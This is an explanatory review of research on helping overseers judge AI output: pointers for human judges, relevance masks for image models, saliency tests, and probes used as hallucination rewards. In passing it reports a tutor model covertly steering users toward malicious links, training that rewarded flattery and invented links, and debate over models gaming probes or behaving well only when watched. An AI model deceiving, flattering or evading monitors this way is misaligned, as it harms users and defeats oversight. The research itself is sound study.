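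People also had the most to contribute on these tasks. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to get its user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. People tended to notice social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini was better at detecting technical threats. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

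For questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of majority votes rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

| AI's own answer | People without help | People shown two answers | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
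|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, partly because people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI's own answer was wrong. But by Jain and colleagues' measure there was no over-reliance, because people did no worse on these questions with help than without it. Many of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. The intervals for the two gains also overlap, so the help may have depended less on the AI being right than the averages suggest.

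Sometimes the suggestions worked as pointers. On questions about long stories, a candidate answer gave people something specific to look for, so they could find the relevant passage and check it. On tedious tasks, such as working through nested logical expressions, people seemed to use the suggestions to avoid the work. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

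In a third condition, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked people to answer the rest. This directs people's attention without showing them a proposed answer to the whole question, but the AI chooses where to direct it. The method failed on all 17 deception cases in the test. In one conversation where the tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, the AI produced ten questions about gardening, the apparent topic, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

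### Research that begins from the AI's answer

People may also misuse good evidence if they already know the AI's answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions each had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. The AI answered 75% of them correctly.

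In the first experiment, 192 people guessed an answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the AI's answer.

Reading both arguments gave no significant overall advantage (73% versus 69%). It made people move less toward the AI's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs confirmation. Debate improved the overall performance of the human judges studied by Carro and colleagues, but the opposing fact-checks at Google DeepMind brought no improvement.

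The second experiment tested feedback much closer to a pure pointer. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, ranked by priority, with no judgment of whether GPT-4's answer was right. For a translation into Lojban, the first item was the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

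The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. In the first wave of participants, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when people earned a bonus for each right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the items were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment mostly tested mediocre pointers.

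In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of the AI's argument made people more confident in its conclusion. Suppose an argument makes six claims, and one is false and makes the conclusion wrong. Someone who checks three claims at random will miss the false one half the time and, having confirmed three claims, will believe the wrong answer more strongly. A pointer to the false claim would prevent this, but a pointer to a true one could make it worse.

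Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output and were right 73% of the time, about as often as the other groups. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer may have held back some capable researchers.

Neither experiment matched an encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have relied on their own confidence, answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy requires no skill at finding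 the model's mistakes, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

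## Image models told which parts of a picture to use

Fact-checkers could ignore the evidence an AI selected for them. Developers can make a pointer harder for an image model to ignore by building it into the training objective. The model still learns from the right answer for each picture, but its score also gets worse if it relies on the wrong region.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds, and in its training pictures every water bird is over water and every land bird is over land. It could learn to recognize either the birds or the water. Both rules label every training picture correctly, so training on those labels does not favor one over the other, and more pictures of the same kind would not help. The rules give different labels only when a picture breaks the pattern, such as one of a duck in a forest.

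Training often settles on one of the rules anyway. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) showed this with pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could have used either rule, but it learned the corner rule in every run. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the set, made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included marked pictures, 50 were enough.

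### Penalizing sensitivity to the wrong region

The method adds a penalty to the usual loss. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss for one picture is

loss = −log p(right label) + λ × Σᵢ Aᵢ gᵢ².

Aᵢ is 1 if someone has marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity gᵢ is the rate at which the network's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, change as the pixel gets brighter. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, a sensitivity of 0.03 adds 0.9 to the loss at a marked pixel and nothing at an unmarked one. That 0.9 is more than the loss of 0.69 from giving the right label a probability of 50%.

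Ross and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, each digit had its own shade of square, but in the test pictures the shade was random. A network trained only on labels got 99.6% of the training pictures right but 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

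In this method, the marked pixels are the ones the network should ignore. Ross and colleagues chose to mark irrelevant pixels because the network's sensitivity to them should be zero, whereas nobody knows in advance how sensitive it should be to a relevant pixel. They also warn against choosing λ by accuracy on held-out pictures from the same source. Those pictures contain the same misleading cue, so a network that uses it will score well.

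An overseer who cannot mark regions can instead train several networks that use different rules and have an expert choose among them. Ross and colleagues produced such networks by training one, penalizing the next for using the pixels the first had relied on most, and repeating the process. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of one trained without squares. The expert would have to judge the networks' reasons but would not have to mark any pictures.

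### Matching attention weights to a map

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, split a picture into patches and turn each patch into a token. As the model writes an answer, it combines information from earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. The model has many layers, each with several parallel "heads", and each head calculates its own set of weights.

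These weights differ from attention in the everyday sense. A person who attends to part of a picture usually notices what is there. An attention weight is a proportion in one step of a calculation, and information from a patch can also reach the answer by other routes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in *Attend to Evidence*. Their trained model answered 82.3% of 1,000 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 10.9% when they covered the part of the picture that contained the evidence, but only to 74.4% when they instead suppressed the attention weights on that part in one layer.

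Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, trained models to match their attention weights to a target map. If Pᵢ is the target weight for patch i and Qᵢ is the model's weight, averaged over the heads of a layer, the total loss is

loss = answer loss + λ × average over layers of Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ).

Suppose a picture has four patches and the target is 0.7 for one and 0.1 for each of the others. A model that gives each patch 0.25 incurs an extra loss of about 0.45, and a model that matches the target incurs none. These weights are shares of the attention that goes to the picture, so the loss doesn't directly affect how much attention the picture gets overall.

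The researchers built the maps automatically from the geometry of artificial pictures or from existing annotations of photographs. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

| Task | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting where two lines cross | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| Tracing whether a line joins two points | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
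| Locating a red square in a grid | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Locating an object in a photograph | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Trained on grids, tested on photographs | 16.8 | 16.1 | 22.0 |
| Trained on photographs, tested on grids | 6.1 | 11.2 | 19.3 |

The maps improved every result, including the two that tested the model on a different kind of picture from those it had learned on. On RefCOCO, an established test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the model was already above 90% and the maps added less than a point. The grid result may be less reliable than it looks, because most of the scores on that task are multiples of 1/49, which suggests the test may have had only 49 pictures. If so, the model got just eight more pictures right with the maps.

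In the locating tasks, the map marks the answer itself, so it repeats the answer in another form. In the counting task, it is closer to a pure pointer because it shows the location of the crossings, but the model still has to count them. None of these tests removed or reversed a misleading cue, and the main comparisons didn't include training on random maps.

The form of the loss matters too. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) compared a target map over the signer's hands and face with a penalty on attention to the background. The map raised a translation-quality score from 36.8 to 42.2, while the penalty lowered it slightly, to 36.5. The penalty doesn't specify how the model should distribute attention within the foreground, so a model can satisfy it by putting all its attention on a few foreground tokens and ignoring the rest of the hands and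 face.

### Tests that reverse the misleading cue

Removing the misleading cue, as in the digit test, shows whether a model needs it. Reversing the cue is a harsher test, because a model that relies on it will then do worse than chance. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) reversed a misleading cue in chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

In their first task, a network had to recognize an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. The researchers marked the edges of the pictures as irrelevant because the two sources differed there. In the second task, recognizing pneumonia, the misleading cue was whether the X-ray had been taken from the front or the back, and boxes marked the signs of disease.

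The table gives an AUC and an overlap score for each task. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. The overlap score measures how much the pixels the network was most sensitive to overlapped with the region marked as relevant, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
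| Labels only | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Irrelevant pixels scrambled | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| Same internal features with and without scrambling | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
| GradMask, a newer sensitivity penalty | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

Some uses of the marks helped a great deal. On pneumonia, the network trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. Training it to produce the same internal features whether or not the irrelevant pixels were scrambled raised the AUC to 0.68. But the original penalty, which had worked well on the digits, didn't help on either task.

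Relying on the marked region was also only loosely related to getting the answer right. On pneumonia, GradMask produced the best overlap but did no better than guessing. The most accurate network had less overlap than the one trained on labels alone. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always lie in a particular part of the image. A change of view or scanner can alter how the lungs themselves look, and marking the lungs would not exclude that change.

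The marks could also hurt performance when there was no misleading cue to suppress. When the two views were balanced across sick and healthy patients, training on labels alone gave an AUC of 0.76 on pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for the method that had done best when the cue was reversed.

Large gains are also possible without any pointer to the useful regions. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) added small networks that select which parts of a picture's internal features to keep. The classifier receives only those parts, and a further loss pushes the kept share down to 25 or 35% of the area. The model has to find the useful regions from the labels alone.

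On the version of the Waterbirds data in which background and bird type always match in training, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 39.6% to 78.1%. On TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change between training and test, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 77.4%. The labels still don't indicate whether to use the bird or the background, so the model presumably uses the bird because the limit on area suits a compact object. A small misleading cue, such as the grey square on the digits, might also fit within that limit.

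Alshami and colleagues also measured what share of the model's apparent reliance was on the bird. This share rose from 57.2% to 68.5% for the best model on Waterbirds. But another version gained 37.5 points in accuracy while its share stayed at 57.2%, so the gain did not depend on a visible shift toward the bird.

### Random regions as a control

A model trained on marked regions may improve because of the extra penalty rather than the regions themselves. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by deliberately marking the wrong regions. They used VQA-CPv2, a set of questions about pictures in which the most common answers differ between training and test. A model that has learned to answer "tennis" to most questions about sport, without using the picture, will do badly on it.

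Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by training models to be more sensitive to regions that people considered important. In the replication, HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% using those regions. It reached 48.0% with the importance scores inverted, so that the least relevant regions counted most, and 48.1% with random scores, even when the scores changed in every pass through the data. SCR showed the same pattern.

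Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalty helped by making the models rely less on which answers were common in training. HINT's accuracy on the training questions had fallen from 84.0% to 73.9%. Both methods lowered test accuracy on a related dataset where the same answers were common in training and test. To confirm the explanation, they replaced the regions with a term that pushed the model's scores for all answers toward zero. With this term applied to 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

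Later studies with the same control got a different result. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, to have low sensitivity to those regions, and to match human judgments of importance. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B by reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong verdicts and added an attention map like Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's. The table compares the studies' accuracy in percent.

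| Study and test | No regions | Right regions | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues, HINT, changed answers | 40.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, SCR, changed answers | 40.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Ying and colleagues, artificial scenes, changed answers | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| Ying and colleagues, photographs, changed answers | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, average of three tests | 79.6 | 81.8 | 76.2 |

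In the last three rows, random regions made the models worse than no regions, so the gain must have come from the content of the marks. A convincing experiment compares the right regions with both random regions and no regions. The random regions should match the real ones in size and number, and the rest of the training should stay the same. Without random regions, a general effect of the penalty can be mistaken for an effect of pointing. But comparing only right and random regions exaggerates the benefit when random ones do harm. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the right regions beat random ones by 5.6 points and training on verdicts alone by 2.2.

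A third comparison is with the best method that needs no marks. A model that Ying and colleagues trained on pictures with randomly hidden regions reached 39.1% on the artificial scenes, so using the right regions added 4.7 points, not the full 7. Most of the earlier methods they tested did not beat the baselines without marks. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a model that uses the right evidence shouldn't get much worse on its training questions.

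Poor data may explain part of the earlier failure. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, a 2024 study of these methods, found that only 30% of the training questions in one experiment came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The models received a list of objects from a detector. The detector had often missed or misidentified the relevant object, in which case marking it as important couldn't help the model.

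### How accurate the marks have to be

Small errors in the marks seem to matter little. Hu and colleagues shifted the boxes in half of their training examples so that they overlapped only partly with the originals, and the average fell by 0.6 points. Compared with verdicts alone, completely wrong boxes lowered the average by 3.4 points, while right ones raised it by 2.2. If these effects simply added up, the boxes would have to be right about 61% of the time to improve on verdicts alone.

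Hu and colleagues applied the attention map only when the model's answer was correct. When they applied it to every answer, the average fell to 78.4%, below the 79.6% for verdicts alone. They suggest that a wrong answer is a poor example of how to use the evidence, even if the box is right.

Models can draw the marks instead of people, but they may choose them badly. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with one attention loss and regions from four automatic sources. Three were models that were given the question and the right answer and drew a box around whatever seemed relevant. To test regions for the fourth source, a program divided the picture into objects, an image generator redrew them one at a time, and two judge models answered the question again. A region counted as relevant if redrawing it made both judges less confident in the right answer.

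| Source of the regions | Overlap with human marks | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.3% |
| VisCoT | 0.20 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.38 | 81.0% |
| Molmo 2, trained to point at objects | 0.63 | 83.0% |
| Redrawing test | 0.74 | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose with the overlap, and two of the sources made the model worse than training on answers alone. One of those sources was a much larger model from the same family as the model being trained, so greater general ability did not guarantee a useful pointer. The overlaps come from only 50 questions, all of which the redrawing test could label. Also, a box can't match an irregular outline as closely as a mask can.

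The regions from the redrawing test also helped Gemma 3 4B, a model from another company, raising its accuracy from 74.3% with answers alone to 77.8%. The Qwen model's gains on three other sets of questions were smaller, at 0.3, 0.4 and 2.5 points. The test can miss relevant regions. For a question about whether an object casts a shadow, for example, it may mark the object but not the shadow. It found usable regions for only about 40% of the questions, and it needs the right answer to find them.

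### Whether saliency maps show what a model uses

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its apparent influence on the output. Overseers use these maps to check whether a model relies on the right evidence, and several of the methods above train on them. If the map is inaccurate, a model can learn to produce one that looks better without changing what it relies on.

Ying and colleagues found signs of this. Among predictions whose saliency maps reflected the model's behaviour well, about 90% were correct when the maps agreed most with human judgments, and about 12.5% when they agreed least. When the maps were unreliable, agreement with human judgments had almost no relation to accuracy.

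A recent test on text suggests that unreliable maps are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence containing a password in a long irrelevant passage and asked Llama 2 7B for the password. A good map should put nearly all its weight on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. Popular methods put more than half the weight on the irrelevant passage even in short prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. They often highlighted punctuation and common words such as "the". The result may not apply directly to pictures, and the test assumes that the irrelevant text had no influence on the answer.

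Changing the input gives more direct evidence of which parts of a picture a model uses. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) counts an answer as properly based on the picture only if it stays the same when the model receives just the relevant objects and changes when it receives just the irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues covered either the evidence or an equally large region elsewhere in the picture. Covering the evidence lowered accuracy more than covering the other region did, by 65.2 points for the model trained with the attention map and 53.8 points for a model trained on verdicts alone. The attention map therefore increased reliance on the evidence, but training on verdicts alone produced most of it.

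Even tests of this kind may not reveal how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. Ying and colleagues studied many models trained on the artificial scenes and found that accuracy on familiar questions predicted accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies, with a correlation of 0.86. Adding three measures of whether the models used the right regions did not improve the prediction, which then had a correlation of 0.85.

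## Probes that locate doubtful claims inside a model's text

A probe, unlike a saliency map, can estimate whether a claim a model has just written is false. A good enough probe can point to doubtful claims in text that nobody has checked, and its scores can serve as a reward in training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes in both ways to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

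### Marking claims and judging them

The simplest probe takes the activations at one token, a long list of numbers h, and calculates

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Training fits the probe's weights w and constant b to labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. Prasad and colleagues used slightly larger probes, small networks that combine the activations of several tokens.

Prasad and colleagues use one probe to locate claims and another to judge them. The first decides whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the text into names, dates, figures and other checkable claims. The second reads the activations across each claim and estimates the probability that it is false. The system flags a claim if the estimate is at least 0.7, so the model receives both a pointer to a specific claim and a verdict that the claim is doubtful. Prasad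 and colleagues found that they needed both steps to detect false claims reliably.

The probes were trained on answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims from these answers and checked each one twice using web search. It labeled 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided, including those on which the two checks disagreed. On other answers by Gemma, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

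### Keep, retract or correct

Once a claim is flagged, the system works as follows:

1. A separate prompt tells the model which claim is in doubt. The model can keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes a short continuation to match.
2. In the in-text version, the system places a retraction or correction directly after the claim. The model then continues its answer from there.
3. The probes scan the new text for the next doubtful claim, up to 30 times per answer.

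This resembles the backtracking that Tyen and colleagues used on reasoning errors, except that the false claim stays in the text, followed by its correction. In one answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began to describe a raid on a logging operation, then corrected itself and explained that the government had seized company records.

Without training, Gemma handled flagged claims badly. When told about 1.14 million of its own false claims, it tried to correct 48%, kept 39% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections that Gemini graded succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions. Gemma therefore repaired about 7% of the false claims and properly withdrew about 9%. Most of the failed corrections did not address the error, and some changed the wrong part of the claim. For obscure facts, knowing where the mistake is often isn't enough, because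 the model may never have learned the correct information, such as a date.

Prasad and colleagues then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning. Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and two more probes graded them. One estimated whether a correction had fixed the error, and the other whether a retraction had withdrawn the right thing. These estimates became the reward if the original Gemma judged the response readable and specific. Retractions are easier to get right, so the researchers capped their reward at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections. A further adjustment pushed the model toward three corrections for every two retractions.

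### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 new questions. The table breaks this down, using averages over three runs calculated from the paper's full results. The third column subtracts the false claims the model corrected or retracted and adds the true claims it wrongly changed.

| Set-up | False claims written per answer | Remaining after corrections | Total reduction |
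|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept outside the text | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Untrained model, corrections in the text | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Same, choosing among 32 responses per claim | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the running text, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 come from the corrections themselves, after subtracting the damage to true claims.

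So 48 of the 58 points depend on having the pointer while the model is answering. Only the other 10 transfer to answering without it, but that improvement seems genuine. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers about half the time. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. The largest drop was 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

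With the same probes, the untrained model did as well with corrections in its text as the trained model did with corrections kept outside the text. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, about 25 points of the untrained model's reduction came from the corrections' effect on later text. An early correction keeps the model from building on a false claim, and it may also make the model more careful. In *Feedback That Backfires*, by contrast, leaving a failed tool call in view made models more likely to repeat it. The results may differ because here a correction immediately follows the error.

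None of the set-ups inserted corrections after randomly chosen claims, so we can't tell how much of the 35 points depends on flagging the right claims and how much comes from repeatedly interrupting the model with a reminder to check its facts. In the image experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, random regions worked as well as the right ones. The in-text corrections also reduced the number of claims per answer from about 64 to 59, but this explains little of the improvement, since the share of false claims fell from 28% to 16%.

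Reinforcement learning added something beyond the labelled data. Prasad and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma to imitate the responses used to train the reward probes. This version reduced hallucinations by 39.4% with in-text corrections and by 9.6% with corrections outside the text. Without the probes, it made about as many false claims as the untrained model. They evaluated only one run of this version.

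### When the model stops questioning the flag

Before training, Gemma kept about 38% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, probably because the reward covered only corrections and retractions and gave nothing for defending a true claim. The prompt still offered the option to keep a claim, but the trained model treated nearly every flag as if it meant the claim was false.

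This pays off only if the flags are accurate enough. In the best set-up, the trained model successfully handled 58% of the false claims that the probes caught, and it changed every true claim that they wrongly flagged. If q is the share of flags that are right, the corrections remove more errors than they add when

0.58q > 1 − q, which means q > 0.63.

The actual share was about 85%. Even so, the model wrongly changed about 0.9 true claims per answer and successfully handled 3.1 false ones. This calculation ignores the benefit to later text and counts retracting a true claim the same as making a false one.

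The probes also missed 44% of the false claims in this set-up. Of those they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Most successes were therefore retractions, which warn readers about a false claim but don't give them the right information.

In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction ruined the rest of the answer. For example, later in its answer about the Silverthorne case, the model wrongly stated that it was not familiar with the case, then alternated between describing it and retracting its descriptions. Prasad and colleagues expect that a stronger model, trained with corrections in the text, would avoid this kind of breakdown.

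### What the probes cost and what they know

Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's search fees alone would have come to $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, about 90 times the $3,818 cost of computing the reward with probes. But this estimate leaves out the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $58,000 at the same price per search, assuming one search per request. Including them reduces the saving on this one run to between five- and sixfold, though the saving would grow if developers reused the probes.

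A tiny probe can give useful feedback to a much larger model, but these probes were trained on labels from a stronger model that could search the web. A weaker overseer without such a model would need another source of labels. Gemini also graded the final answers, so some of the measured improvement could reflect agreement with Gemini's mistakes. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels by hand.

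The probes extracted information that Gemma could not report when asked. With one attempt per flagged claim, the untrained model corrected or retracted 17% of the false ones. Using the reward probes to choose among 256 attempts raised this to 34%, while using Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings raised it to only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use information in its activations. For example, it may not be confident that the task calls for facts rather than fiction, or its training may have rewarded fluent and confident answers.

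Internal signals can also help without locating anything. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a system that answers questions from supplied documents. A small network read the model's activations and gave each answer a single risk score, and the reward was

reward = α × overlap with the reference answer − λ × risk score.

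With Qwen3-8B, 21.24% of answers contained unsupported claims, about a third lower than the 31.98% for the best competing method. The risk score was a fairly weak signal, with an AUC of only 0.76 on the kind of data it was trained on. The reduction came without any monitor at answer time, so a verdict from inside the model can also produce lasting improvement. But this reduction isn't comparable with Goodfire's 10%, because the answers were shorter, the model was given the evidence, and the competing method differed in more than the risk score.

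### Finding what preference data rewards

Probes can also point people to problems in training data. Preference labels don't include reasons, so if the preferred answers tend to contain more bold text, a model may learn to use bold text even if nobody intended it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such patterns before training. They treat the reward as a combination of scores for separate concepts, so that the ideal trained model π* is related to the original model π₀ by

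log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and cᵢ is the score for concept i, such as politeness or bold text. β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, and K depends only on the prompt. Developers can then remove an unwanted concept by dropping its term from the sum.

Bhalla and colleagues found the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics or styles. They grouped related features and compared how often each group appeared in preferred and rejected answers. They looked for features that were favored in answers on similar topics and, in a second version of the analysis, for features that were favored only for certain kinds of prompt.

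They applied both to Dolci, an open preference dataset, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it to test the predictions. The first version accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features actually changed, and the second for 58%. The second was less accurate probably because many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

Some of the rewarded behaviour was clearly undesirable. In some of Dolci's examples, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and the model did worse on safety tests after training. The analysis also found that the data rewarded flattery towards users who asked about speculative physics, as well as web links in answers on sensitive topics. Almost all the links the trained model produced were invented.

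### Changing what the data teaches

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept.

| Method | How it works | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples or tokens where the concept explains the preference | Worked well for formatting, less well for traits spread across an answer |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the concept in the prompt during training, so the model need not adopt it as a general habit | Reduced planted traits but gave no consistent gain on safeguards |
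| Activation steering | Adds the concept to the model's activations during training, for the same reason | Reduced planted traits, but results on safeguards depended on which answers it changed |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the concept from the reward | Worked well for formatting and most consistently for safeguards |

Reward shaping is the most direct of these. If r is the original reward, s the concept's score and λ the strength of the correction, the new reward is

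r′ = r − λs.

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but the data favours tables, so the answer with a table gets a reward of 1.4 and the plain one gets 1.0. If the table adds 0.4 to the concept score and λ is 1, both answers get 1.0 and the model has no reason to prefer tables. If λ is 2, the answer with a table gets 0.6 and the plain one still gets 1.0. Developers can therefore push a model further in a chosen direction than the data would, whereas filtering can only remove an influence.

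Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It could also make a model more playful, but accuracy on general tests fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the correction.

Precise changes were harder. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of five formatting habits, such as bold text or emoji, the other four usually changed too. Using scores from the sparse autoencoder affected the other habits less but also reduced the targeted habit less. On average, the best method reduced each of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The formula assumes that concepts are independent, but flattery about physics is closely related to flattery in general. The data also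 contained too few examples of flattery for the methods to change it much.

This approach gives the pointer to the developer, who still has to decide which concepts are unwanted. A label such as "adds links to sensitive topics" could describe useful or harmful behavior. Bhalla and colleagues had to inspect the links by hand to learn that they were invented.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

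Both projects use signals from inside a model in training, and researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that ordinary training wastes most of the information in an expert's comments, and that a score spreads its effect over every part of the model that might be relevant. A model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate slang also picks up the slang. Tools that identify the two inside the model could let developers keep only the mathematics.

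The main objection is that training on a probe's signal can make the signal uninformative. A probe measures behaviour imperfectly, so training may improve the probe's score without improving the behaviour. Developers would then be unable to rely on the probe for either monitoring or training. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, raises this objection to Goodfire's work and calls the work an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means optimizing a model against the tools people use to inspect it.

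*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that all training optimizes some imperfect measure. It argues that there is no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's behaviour but not for its internals, and that whether to train on internals depends on facts researchers don't yet know. The strongest concern, it says, is that such training could remove an independent test of whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. The argument continued through 2026, and essays such as *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defended limited versions of the practice.

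Experimental evidence supports parts of both positions. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to be less harmful or more honest using only probe scores and a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the probes stayed fixed, the probe scores improved but the model remained harmful, as the objection predicts. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common and honesty improved, with little loss of general ability. A newly trained probe could still detect each property about as well as before.

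Those probes did not locate faults, because each token in their training examples carried the label of the whole answer. One model trained using these probes responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless, but the model had reinterpreted the request instead of refusing it.

Goodfire's reward probes also stayed fixed, yet the trained model improved. In the first experiment, the probes read the model being trained, and training directly adjusted that model's activations to improve the scores. Goodfire's reward probes instead read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so training could raise the reward only by changing what the model wrote. Training also barely changed the detection rate of the probes that flag claims, which caught 62% of the untrained model's false claims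 and 61% of the trained model's when corrections stayed outside the text.

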